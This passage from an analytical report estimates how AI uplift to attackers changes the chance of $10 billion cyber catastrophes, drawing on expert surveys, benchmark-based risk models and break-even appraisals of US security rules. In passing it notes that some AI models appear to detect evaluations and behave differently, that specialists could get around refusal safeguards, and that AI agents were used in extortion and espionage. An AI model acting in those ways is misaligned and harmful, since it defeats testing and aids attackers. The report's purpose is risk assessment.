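The formula can also understate the chance of success when a group is large. Suppose AI gives a professional hacker a 25% chance of being able to write an elite exploit, and the hacker has an 8% chance of managing everything else. The formula multiplies the 2% chance of being able to do both by the chance that at least one hacker is willing, so the result can't exceed 2%. But if 100 hackers are willing and their abilities are independent, the chance that at least one can do both is 87%. Respondents thought there were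 10,000 to 100,000 hackers at this level.

Halstead and Righetti assumed for simplicity that everyone in a group has the same ability, and now think they should perhaps have included the number of attackers separately. That simplification could make their estimate too low, while treating the groups as independent could make it too high. If two independent groups each had a 10% chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be 19%, but it would be only 10% if a war or a new AI model prompted both to attack in the same years.

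### What the respondents expected

The direct estimates, all from the first wave, rose sharply under the assumed uplift. The baseline probabilities here are calculated from the reported 3.5-fold and threefold increases.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts, baseline | Experts, with uplift | Superforecasters, baseline | Superforecasters, with uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
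| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The model's figures are smaller. Under the model, uplift adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm, and the upper end of each 90% interval is 10 to 100 times the lower end.

Halstead and Righetti don't believe the baseline damage estimates of $10 billion and $15 billion. Worms have cost about $1 billion a year on average since 2009. Smaller, unrecorded worms could explain a gap this large only if they did most of the damage. That is unlikely, because worms spread exponentially and the few largest should account for most of the harm.

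Another possible explanation is the format of the survey's damage question. Respondents gave a probability for each range of total losses, and the expected damage was the sum of each probability times the size of the losses. The median expert gave a 20% chance of losses between $100 million and $1 billion, and a 0.095% chance of losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If we use the middle of each range, the first adds about $110 million to the expected damage and the second adds $5.2 billion. Yet Halstead and Righetti estimate that a single worm could cost at most around $150 billion today.

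People find it very hard to tell 0.1% from 0.01%, and some may have entered a tiny number to avoid writing zero. Here the difference amounts to billions of dollars. These problems can't fully explain the estimates, because respondents saw the calculated total and could change it before confirming, though it is easy to accept a number already on the screen.

The answers don't fit together well either. If the chance of a $10 billion worm is 5% and expected damage is $10 billion a year, years with such a worm would have to average nearly $200 billion in damage, unless smaller worms caused much of the expected damage. The two medians may come from different people, so the mismatch doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it is still a good reason to trust the probabilities more than the damage totals.

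The relative increase is probably more reliable than either. Someone who overestimates the risk in both situations can still get the ratio right. The direct estimates all rose by a factor of roughly three to five. Multiplying the historical average of about $1 billion a year by that factor gives $3 billion to $5 billion a year, which is consistent with the model.

The ratios may instead be similar because people multiply their estimates by a few whenever a question describes a dangerous new ability. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters. The median expert's estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people rose from 0.3% to 1.5% under several assumed AI capabilities, which is also a factor of five even though the danger is different.

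### Restricted release and a head start for defenders

The survey is one of the few that asked how much a protective measure would reduce the risk of a cyber catastrophe. Respondents estimated how two policies would change the chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage, compared with releasing the AI model openly and without safeguards.

Under restricted release, people could use the most capable models only through the developer's own service, and the models would refuse to help with attacks. Five specialists working for a week would not find a general way around the safeguards, but ten specialists working for two months would. Under the head-start policy, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security researchers would get an unrestricted model four months early. Everyone else would have the restricted version until the developer released the model openly.

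The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected each policy to lower the risk. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some thought the effect would be small. Respondents expected restricted release to hinder mainly less skilled attackers, because more capable ones could get past the safeguards or steal the model, and might then sell exploits to others.

The estimate for restricted release also depends on a generous assumption that no open-weight model would be better than the best one available in August 2024. A single developer can't ensure that. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, open models trail closed ones by only four to eight months. The estimate therefore applies only if every leading developer keeps its models closed, and is of little use for predicting what one company would achieve by doing so alone.

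Several respondents doubted that four months was long enough for defenders. Halstead and Righetti cite a figure that software makers took an average of 52 days in 2021 to fix serious flaws that Google's researchers had reported. They also think it plausible that 90% of users of common software install a patch within two weeks to three months. At these speeds, a flaw that defenders find on the first day of the head start would be fixed on most machines between day 66 and day 142. The open release comes around day 120, so a flaw found two months into the head start would probably still be open on many machines then.

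Experience in 2026 supports this concern. Anthropic gave about 150 vetted organisations early access to Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that only 75 flaws had patches by the 22 May update, and that several maintainers of the affected software asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Early access may do more good if someone also pays for the repairs.

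Delay could also account for part of any reduction in the 2026 risk. If a developer holds back open release for the first four months of the year, attackers have the unrestricted model for eight months instead of twelve. That could cut the year's added risk by about a third even if defenders fixed nothing, but the risk would return the following year.

The survey had no questions about what either policy would cost, but a small reduction in risk could be enough to justify the expense. If a head start, including the repair work, costs $100 million a year and each catastrophic worm costs exactly $10 billion, the head start would break even by preventing an average of one worm per century.

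| Yearly chance of a catastrophic worm | Source of the estimate | Reduction needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | Experts, with uplift | 2.4% |
| 15% | Superforecasters, with uplift | 6.7% |
| 12% | Experts, baseline | 8.3% |
| 5% | Superforecasters, baseline | 20% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of the existing risk. If AI has already given ordinary hackers this ability, a head start that removes a tenth of the risk is worth its price on either group's figures. If it hasn't, the same programme would not be worth its price on the superforecasters' estimate.

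### Few experts, and AI that moved faster than they expected

Halstead and Righetti warn that their experts don't represent the whole profession. They recruited people who were available and easy to reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts of the research. The small number of experts is just as serious a problem. Even if four experts were chosen at random, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the profession's median estimate lay outside the range of their answers.

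A median can also hide disagreement. Asked whether states like North Korea could write elite exploits, some experts in the second wave said 1% to 5% and others said more than 50%. The median was 27%, which may not match what any of them believed. Here it would be more useful to know why they disagreed than to know the median.

The agreement between researchers and respondents is weaker evidence than it looks. Halstead and Righetti moved their own estimates closer to the survey's answers for several of the most uncertain capabilities, including those of criminal gangs, so the two sets of estimates are not independent on those points.

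Nobody will be able to score most of these forecasts. If AI doesn't reach the assumed level in the assumed year, we will learn little about whether 41% was a good answer. The superforecasters earned their reputations on political questions that resolved within months or a few years, and they may be no better than anyone else at estimating a one-in-a-thousand risk.

The forecasts of AI progress are easier to judge, and they now look too late. According to the study's summary, the median expert expected the assumed uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, though the main text gives 2032 and 2030. The forecasts were made before Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now call them conservative. Mythos had not met their definition because no unrestricted version was public, but they find it hard to rule out that an open model of the same ability would meet it.

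Such a model may be released soon. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* (2026) estimates that Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, are three to seven months behind American ones. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so if that gap applies to writing exploits, open models would reach the level of Mythos between July and November. A funder choosing a hardening option now should probably give the estimates with uplift at least as much weight as the baseline.

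The respondents were told to assume that the ability existed when they estimated the damage, so being wrong about the date doesn't make their damage estimates wrong. But people who underestimated how fast AI would improve at attack may also have underestimated how fast it would improve at defence.

### What "highly likely" leaves out

Official agencies often express probabilities in words. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in its annual review in November 2026 that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure before 2028. In July, the government had passed on a separate judgement that attackers were highly likely to use AI against known weaknesses in old infrastructure systems by 2028. Both are in EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

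British intelligence analysts use a standard scale, on which "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90% and "likely" roughly 55% to 75%. Euronews turned a "highly likely" forecast into a "likely" one in its headline, *UK likely to face AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028* (2026). Researchers also use the same words for different numbers, so anyone combining such judgements needs the numbers. In Halstead and Righetti's tables, "highly likely" covers 70% to 100%, and "highly unlikely" covers 1% to 5%, where the British scale has 10% to 20%.

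Even a precise probability is of little use if the event is defined too broadly. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. Its definition of such an event includes any with 50 deaths, so the forecast doesn't give the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack.

The British forecasts have no minimum loss. The agency handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and one more, at a single waterworks, could make the ransomware forecast come true. Suppose there is an 85% chance of such an attack before 2028, and no chance of more than one. If one in ten such attacks costs over $10 billion, the chance of a catastrophe is 8.5%. If one in 1,000 does, the chance is less than 0.1%. The forecast of "highly likely" would be correct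 in both cases.

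## What tests of AI systems say about future attackers

Forecasts of AI-assisted attacks depend on a guess about how capable the attackers' AI will be. Researchers can measure part of that capability by giving an AI system security tasks and counting how many it completes. Anyone can repeat the test on the next model and compare the scores. But someone choosing between hardening options needs to know the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss, which the scores don't measure.

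### From a score to a risk estimate

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capabilities as indicators rather than measures of risk. Harm also depends on how many attackers get hold of the AI, what they want, how well their targets are defended and what a successful attack costs.

Even for a single attack, how much a test score matters depends on which step the test measures. Suppose an attack has three steps, with chances of success of 80%, 50% and 5%, so that it works 2% of the time. If AI makes the 50% step certain, the overall chance only doubles, to 4%. If AI raises the 5% step to 50%, the overall chance rises tenfold, to 20%. A mediocre score on a test of the hardest step can therefore be more worrying than a perfect score on a test of the middle step.

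AI companies mostly skip this calculation. They set capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, criticises many of these levels for being yes-or-no cut-offs that use undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few companies have used numbers. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI once suggested a threshold of more than doubling an operator's productivity, then dropped the figure.

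How much a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks raises the risk depends on what limits attackers. They might attempt ten times as many attacks if the limit is money, but no more than before if it is fear of retaliation, as it seems to be for the most capable states.

### Nine attacks and four factors

SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, made one of the first systematic attempts to get from scores to losses. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateurs who redirect invoice payments to a top state unit that steals weapons designs. For each, they multiplied attackers, yearly attempts, chance of success and damage. For ransomware gangs that attack small firms without using AI, the calculation was

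10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% is the product of a gang's chances of completing each step in a series. These chances mostly lie between 50% and 90%, and small gains at every step compound. Nine steps with a 74% chance each give about 6.7% overall, and raising each chance to 81% gives 15%. Halving the chance of any one step halves the total if the attacker can't bypass that step, so the best step to defend may be the one whose chance is cheapest to halve.

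The researchers used two tests to bring in AI. Cybench consists of tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of real flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them. Experts estimated each factor on the assumption that attackers had an AI system able to solve every task up to a given difficulty and were not hindered by safeguards. The models leave out any improvement in defences.

Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the researchers had to improvise a cutoff. The best system they knew of had found five of the BountyBench flaws, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and no others. It had actually missed 12 of those 14 and found three much harder ones,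 and all the later figures depend on simplifications like this one.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part in the scenario of ransomware against small firms. They were each asked for about 50 estimates, with ranges, and revised their answers after a group discussion. The researchers combined the answers using a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values into a yearly loss. It repeats this thousands of times to show how uncertain the total is. Each simulated loss uses only one expert's values because someone who expects many attackers may also expect high damage, and mixing experts would hide those extremes.

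The experts disagreed most about quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers. Some thought AI would bring in new gangs by lowering the skill required. Others replied that skill wasn't the main barrier. They said a criminal also needs a reputation and contacts, and that one ransomware group had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. If the second view is right, estimates of how many attackers AI will add are too high when they are based on test scores.

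### Experts made from a language model

Repeating this process for all nine scenarios would have taken thousands of estimates, so the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight. They asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to make estimates in each of five professional roles, such as malware analyst and threat intelligence analyst. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that language models may have learned enough from academic papers and threat reports to give useful probabilities, and that they are cheap and fast enough to update the estimates as threats change.

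Murray and colleagues compared simulated and human experts on the small-firm scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because these quantities are multiplied together, estimates of attackers, attempts and damage that are each 70% too low give a total about 37 times too low. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one. Their ranges also had a heavier tail, which is the part that matters for catastrophes.

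Nobody knows the right answer, so the humans may be the ones who are wrong. But one model played all five roles, so their opinions are not independent, and their close agreement is weak evidence that they are correct. The simulated experts also sometimes expected less risk from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though it was assumed to be able to solve all the easier ones too.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the models' estimate of risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The estimate rose most for fraud by amateurs, because AI can write personal messages and collect information about victims. It fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, but part of the fall seems to be an accident of how these experts gave their ranges.

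Suppose, as a simplified example, that the baseline for damage is $10 million in nine cases out of ten and $100 million in the tenth, an average of $19 million. To reflect AI making attacks a little worse, a simulated expert gives an estimate of about $12 million, with a narrow range on either side. The average falls by more than a third when it should have risen, because the estimate leaves out the $100 million case. The same error could have made the increases in the other seven scenarios too small.

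The study gives detailed dollar results for ransomware against small firms, using the simulated experts:

| Attackers' AI | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely yearly loss | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available in late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve the hardest tasks used from both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

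Dividing these figures by the $102 million baseline would not give the uplift, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the middle column holds the peaks of very lopsided distributions, whose averages are higher. The ranges are more informative. With late-2025 AI, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one.

Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They call the results illustrative and consider them more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. Even these uses need care, because the scenarios in which risk fell show that the method can get the direction wrong.

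The study also covers hardly any catastrophic harm. The $2.9 billion is a yearly total of many attacks costing around $1 million each, so none of it counts towards a $10 billion threshold for single events. In the scenario closest to a catastrophe, sabotage of a large American electricity company cuts off power to about a million customers. If that means 2.5 million people, and losses rise in proportion to the time people spend without power, the outage would have to last about four weeks to cost $10 billion by GovAI's estimate of blackout costs.

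The researchers asked for uncertainty about average harm, not the chance of an extreme year. They suggest modelling the tail separately and note that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

### Updating the estimate as evidence arrives

SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain quantity with a table of probabilities, and arrows show which quantities affect which others. When someone learns the state of one node, the probabilities of the rest change by the rules of probability. *Toward Risk Thresholds* proposes using such networks to decide when AI risk has become intolerable, and illustrates the idea with phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people.

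A small network needs only three nodes. One is whether attackers' AI writes at an expert level, and another is whether a company has a strong email filter. Both affect the last, whether an employee opens a malicious email during some period. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI is expert-level and a 60% chance that the filter is strong, independently of each other. The chance that an employee opens the email is then, with invented numbers:

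| | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AI | 10% | 40% |
| Less capable AI | 2% | 12% |

Weighting the four cells by their probabilities gives

(0.3 × 10%) + (0.2 × 40%) + (0.3 × 2%) + (0.2 × 12%) = 14%

If a new test shows that the attackers' AI is expert-level, only the top row still applies, and the chance that an employee opens a malicious email rises to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40%, or 22%. The network can also be used to reason from effects to causes. If an employee has opened a malicious email and nobody has tested the AI, the probability that it is expert-level rises from 50% to 79%.

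The network can also estimate how much risk a defence removes. Before the test, ensuring that the filter was strong would have lowered the chance from 14% to 6%, a fall of 8 percentage points. After the test, it lowers the chance from 22% to 10%, a fall of 12 points. Better attackers have made the filter more valuable, although more risk now remains even when the filter is strong.

To set a threshold, the Berkeley researchers would add a node for the overall level of risk, with states such as "high" and "intolerable", and track the probability of each state as new test results and incident reports come in. If regulators had set a limit of 20% in the example, the new test result would have pushed the probability over it and triggered the agreed response. Varying one node at a time would show which change in AI would push the risk over the limit, or which defence would do most to bring it back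 under.

The study proposes no limit of its own and treats what counts as intolerable as a choice for society, not a statistical question. It acknowledges that data on AI-enabled incidents are scarce, that industry reports may exaggerate the threats that sell products, and that someone has to revise both the network's structure and its numbers as attackers change their methods. There is also no record of intolerable events against which to check its predictions.

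A network's main advantage may be that it shows where people disagree. Two experts who put the risk at 5% and 20% can compare their tables and may find that they differ only over the filter. But agreement on every table wouldn't help if the network left out something important, such as the possibility that attackers would make far more attempts once an attack became profitable, or that governments would intervene once losses became large.

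### Newer AI, and what attackers have done so far

AI is now well past the level SaferAI treated as the state of the art. In May 2024 a leading model, GPT-4o, solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, according to Murray and colleagues. By autumn 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks its developer tested it on. The following spring, Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in real software. In the study's scenario involving a large electricity company, the simulated experts had judged that late-2025 AI couldn't help much with sophisticated attack code, but that AI able to solve the hardest test tasks probably could. The study's results for the more capable AI therefore deserve more weight now.

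Test results can also be hard to interpret because some AI models show signs of detecting when they are being evaluated, and a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

Reports of misuse show that AI lets more people carry out attacks, and carry them out faster. *Toward Risk Thresholds* describes two cases that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. In the other, AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Both cases were serious but far from catastrophic in scale. The criminal's highest demand was $500,000, so the 17 demands totalled at most $8.5 million.

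This evidence can understate or overstate AI's role in attacks. A developer can see misuse of its own service but not of an open-weight model running on an attacker's computer, so the known cases are probably a small part of the total. Broad trends can make AI look more important than it is. An industry group counted 311% more phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2020, but the comparison starts more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

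Experiments can isolate AI's contribution more cleanly. In a 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, which the Berkeley study cites, 54% of people clicked on links in automated, personalised phishing messages, against 12% for ordinary ones. Messages written by human experts did about as well. AI therefore made an amateur's messages more than four times as effective, while an expert would have gained speed but almost no extra success per message. AI also helped defenders, as a model in the same trial recognised 97% of phishing messages without a false alarm.

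### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do, but the early release of Claude Mythos to vetted organisations showed that maintainers may not be able to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. If AI found 5,000 flaws in widely used software and maintainers could fix 25 a month, fixing them all would take nearly 17 years.

Maintainers would presumably fix the most dangerous flaws first, so the risk would fall faster than the number of unfixed flaws. Using more AI to find flaws wouldn't reduce that number, but funding maintainers might, and so might AI that writes and tests the repairs.

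GovAI argues that risk may rise for weeks or months after attackers gain a new capability, before defenders catch up. Whether this is a brief problem or a lasting one depends on how often it happens. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is normally 1% a year. A new AI model raises it to a rate of 4% a year for three months, and then defenders' fixes lower it to 0.5%. The chance is about 1.4% in the first year and 0.5% in the second, so the model lowers the total risk over two years from about 2% to 1.9%.

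But if an equally large advance arrives every three months, defenders never reach the safer period, and the rate stays at 4%. New models have been coming out months apart, though few bring an advance as large as the one in the example.

### How long a hardening benefit lasts

Better attackers can increase the amount of risk a hardening option removes while reducing the share it removes. Suppose attackers need 30 days after a patch comes out to exploit the flaw it fixes. A company that takes 60 days to install patches is exposed for 30 days, and one that takes 20 days isn't exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the slow company is exposed for 58 days and the fast one for 18. Faster patching then prevents 40 days of exposure instead of 30, but that is only 69% of the exposure instead of all of it. The remaining 18 days still matter because a fast-moving worm might need only one.

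Some measures depend less on defenders being faster than attackers. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the simulated experts consistently treated properly separated networks and offline backups as barriers that better AI wouldn't overcome, however high its test scores. This is only the opinion of one language model from 2025, and many networks are less separate than their diagrams show. But the reasoning is sound for systems that really are disconnected, because an attacker can't send commands to them over a network.

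For this reason, the comparison should include how long each option lasts. A utility might have $20 million to spend on either faster patching or separating its networks. Faster patching averts $20 million of expected catastrophic loss a year, but attackers get round it after two years. Separation averts only $8 million a year but lasts ten years. Comparing the first year alone would favour patching.

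Over their whole lives, patching averts $40 million in losses and separation averts $80 million. Spreading each cost over the years of benefit gives the same result. Patching costs $10 million a year and averts $2 per dollar, while separation costs $2 million a year and averts $4 per dollar. Discounting later savings at 3% a year, to reflect a preference for earlier benefits, reduces the totals to about $38 million and $68 million, so separation still averts more.

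A temporary surge in risk can change how the options compare. The table below leaves out discounting and assumes that the chance of a catastrophe is three times as high for the first two years, and that each option removes the same share of the risk as before.

| | Faster patching | Separated networks |
|---|---|---|
| Steady risk | $40 million ($2.00 per dollar) | $80 million ($4.00 per dollar) |
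| Triple risk for two years | $120 million ($6.00 per dollar) | $112 million ($5.60 per dollar) |
| Triple risk for two years, separation takes two years to build | $120 million ($6.00 per dollar) | $80 million ($4.00 per dollar) |

With the surge, patching averts slightly more than separation, because all of its benefit falls in the dangerous years. If the utility also needs two years to separate its networks, separation comes too late for the surge and patching averts clearly more. The ranking also depends on how long the surge lasts. If the risk is triple for only one year and separation is in place from the start, separation averts $96 million and patching $80 million.

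## How governments weigh the costs and benefits of security rules

When a government orders companies to harden their systems, it can usually estimate what the rule will cost but not how much catastrophic risk it will remove. A utility choosing between patching and separation has the same problem. US agencies often start from the cost and calculate how much risk the rule would have to remove to justify it.

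This method, break-even analysis, calculates how much a rule must achieve for its benefit to equal its cost. Suppose a rule costs C dollars a year, saves R dollars a year in routine losses and guards against a catastrophe that would cost L dollars. It breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of the catastrophe by

Δp = (C − R) ÷ L

If a rule costs $100 million a year, saves nothing in routine losses and guards against a $10 billion event, it has to lower the yearly chance of that event by one percentage point to break even, or prevent one such event per century on average. If it also saves $60 million a year in routine losses, it has to lower the chance by only 0.4 points, or prevent one event every 250 years.

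Break-even analysis sets this target but doesn't show whether the rule meets it. Lowering the chance of a catastrophe from 3% a year to 2% would be enough. But if the chance is only 0.6% to begin with, eliminating it would avert just $60 million a year in expected losses. Ten years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the rule had worked, because the chance of that is 74% at a 3% yearly risk and 82% at 2%.

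### Railways and pipelines

In November 2024 the US Transportation Security Administration proposed a cybersecurity rule for pipelines, railways and some bus companies. The rule would require higher-risk pipeline and rail operators to run a comprehensive programme for managing cyber risk (TSA, 2024). The full proposal estimates that the rule, as proposed, would cost $307.8 million a year, and includes a break-even analysis for each industry (Federal Register, 2024).

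| | Yearly cost | Assumed loss | Required fall in yearly chance | Equivalent to preventing one every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight railways | $98.2 million | $10 billion | 0.98 points | 102 years |
| Passenger railways and transit | $125.7 million | $4 billion | 3.1 points | 32 years |
| Pipelines | $83.7 million | $10 billion | 0.84 points | 120 years |

The assumed losses are the weak part of TSA's analysis. TSA uses a railway trade association's estimate that a nationwide freight shutdown would cost more than $2 billion a day, so a $10 billion loss means a shutdown of about five days. For pipelines, TSA simply assumes that a widespread disruption would cost $1 billion to $2 billion a day.

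A real attack was much milder. In May 2021 ransomware shut a major fuel pipeline to the East Coast for six days, and average petrol prices in the affected areas rose by 4 cents a gallon. If drivers there bought 100 million gallons a day, they paid an extra $4 million a day. This estimate leaves out shortages, rerouted flights and the company's own losses, and an attack on several pipelines at once could be far worse. Still, a single long shutdown doesn't necessarily cause a $10 billion loss.

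TSA also repeated the analysis assuming that many operators already had some of the required protections. The yearly cost for freight railways then falls to $65.9 million, and the rule breaks even if it prevents one $10 billion incident every 152 years. But TSA lowered only the cost and didn't account for the smaller benefit. A railway that already has backups gains no protection from an order to make them, so the rule would also remove less risk, and the lower target isn't necessarily easier to meet.

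TSA never estimates how likely any of these incidents is. It concludes that the benefits are likely to justify the cost, partly because of a catastrophic risk that it calls real but unquantifiable. That conclusion may be right, but the break-even figures don't support it without an estimate of how likely the incidents are.

### Ships and ports

The Coast Guard's cybersecurity rule for American ships, ports and offshore facilities took effect on 16 July 2025, according to Byte Back. Companies already have to report cyber incidents, and by July 2027 they must name a security officer, assess their systems and submit a security plan, Lewis explains in *Washington Watch*.

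The Coast Guard's final rule (Federal Register, 2025) costs about $138.7 million a year. The agency says it can't put a value on the benefits because it doesn't know how many attacks would happen without the rule, how much harm they would do, how well the required measures work, or which measures companies would have adopted anyway. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported this without giving a benefit figure of its own.

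The Coast Guard describes past attacks that the rule might have prevented instead of giving an estimate. One is the NotPetya attack on a global shipping company, which lost nearly $300 million. To break even, the rule would have to prevent one loss of that size about every two years, or one $10 billion loss every 72 years.

The Coast Guard thinks patching would probably have prevented the shipping company's losses, but this is less certain because NotPetya also stole passwords and used them to reach patched computers. The company's recovery is stronger evidence for offline backups. The company found one clean copy of some essential data, on a server in Ghana that a power cut had knocked offline before the attack. With planned offline backups, it would not have had to rely on a power cut. But almost any missing control looks valuable when cases are chosen after the fact, and such cases don't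 show how often similar attacks would happen.

The most useful part of the analysis covers a single requirement, that companies hire testers to try to break into their systems every five years. Dropping it would save about $11.2 million a year, so the tests break even if they prevent one $10 billion event about every 900 years. A buyer needs this kind of marginal comparison. The Coast Guard kept the tests, but again did not estimate how much risk they remove.

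### Rules that require reporting

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) works less directly. It would require companies to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule. It sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still under review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

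The available estimates are for the 2024 proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* gives a total cost of about $2.6 billion over 11 years, and Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* puts compliance costs at about $1.4 billion. According to CRN's *CISA*, the proposal covers 316,244 organisations and would produce 210,525 reports by the end of 2033, so the total cost is roughly $12,000 per report.

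The rule would cost about $236 million a year, so it would break even if it prevented one $10 billion event every 42 years. Reports protect others only if CISA spots a pattern and warns them, and they act in time. Reports could also provide loss data that every other appraisal lacks, but break-even analysis leaves out this benefit unless someone estimates the value of the information.

Unlike the Coast Guard, the European Commission put a figure on benefits. In its 2020 proposal for NIS2, the European Union's main law on the security of essential services, it estimated that newly covered companies would have to raise their security spending by up to 22% in the first years, and companies already under the previous law by up to 12%. The Commission expected this to reduce the cost of incidents by €118 billion over ten years. That figure can be compared with the costs, but it doesn't separate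 catastrophes from routine harm.

### What one incident costs

Any benefit figure depends on loss estimates, which vary widely. CISA's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020) compared the main databases, surveys and disaster scenarios. In the main commercial databases, the average cost of an American incident ranged from $394,000 to $19.9 million, and the median from about $56,000 to almost $1.9 million.

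The choice between these numbers can decide whether a rule passes a break-even test. Using the highest average, TSA's proposal for freight railways would pay for itself by preventing five incidents a year, which seems possible among 73 railways. Using the lowest median, it would have to prevent about 1,750 a year, or 24 per railway.

The averages are also unstable, as is usual with heavy-tailed losses. Two studies used different editions of one database to calculate the cost of incidents at public bodies. Between the two studies, the average rose from $2 million to $13 million while the median fell from about $170,000 to $132,000. A cost-benefit analysis based on the average would have made protection look more than six times as valuable, even though the typical incident cost less.

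Estimates of the country's total yearly loss mostly ranged from under $1 billion to $242 billion. One RAND simulation had a median of $242 billion but a 95th percentile of $7.7 trillion. To cover its cost, CIRCIA would have to eliminate nearly a quarter of all losses if they totaled $1 billion a year, but only a tenth of 1% if they totaled $242 billion. The Congressional Research Service mentions the rule's cost alongside an even larger loss estimate, over $450 billion, which makes almost any rule look cheap.

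CISA concludes that neither national totals nor disaster scenarios are a sound baseline for cost-benefit analysis. It prefers to build estimates from individual incidents and has pooled more than 5,000 of them. This is good advice for routine harm, but all the data come from convenience samples, meaning whatever cases the collectors could get. Data breaches are overrepresented, and the most capable attackers may hardly appear. An agency that wants to justify a rule by the catastrophes it prevents still has little choice but to use scenarios.

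### One catastrophe, several rules

Agencies appraise their rules separately, so several agencies can count the same prevented catastrophe as a benefit. The table shows what each US rule would need to prevent to justify its costs if it had no other benefits. The cost estimates use slightly different years and discount rates, but this makes little difference here.

| Rule | Status | Yearly cost | One $10 billion event prevented every |
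|---|---|---|---|
| TSA, railways and pipelines | Proposed November 2024 | $308 million | 32 years |
| Coast Guard, ships and ports | In force since July 2025 | $139 million | 72 years |
| CIRCIA, incident reports | Final version under review in November 2026 | $236 million | 42 years |
| All three | | $683 million | 15 years |

Johansmeyer's list of major cyber losses includes only one event of at least $10 billion since 2008, or about one every 16 years worldwide. The three rules would therefore have to prevent catastrophes in the United States slightly more often than catastrophes have recently happened anywhere.

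This isn't a fair judgment of the rules, because they should also prevent smaller losses, and AI may make large ones more frequent. But it shows that it isn't enough for each rule to pass its own cost-benefit test. If one attack would stop both the ports and the railways, preventing it avoids the loss only once, so the full benefit can be counted for only one of the two rules.

The separate tests also don't show where the next dollar would do the most good. The Coast Guard compared different schedules for its break-in tests, and TSA considered covering only the largest operators, which would cut the number of freight railways covered from 73 to six. Neither comparison helps a government choose between ports and pipelines. *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* (Orton, 2026) considers how a new White House executive order on AI could reshape funding and security standards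 for essential services. More money and stricter standards won't settle which sectors should come first unless agencies also have to compare costs and risk reductions across sectors.

### The argument over counterterrorism

The US had a similar dispute over terrorism. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that the country was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of 11 September 2001. They calculated the benefit of this extra spending as the number of attacks that would otherwise succeed each year, times the loss from each attack, times the share of the risk that the extra security removes.

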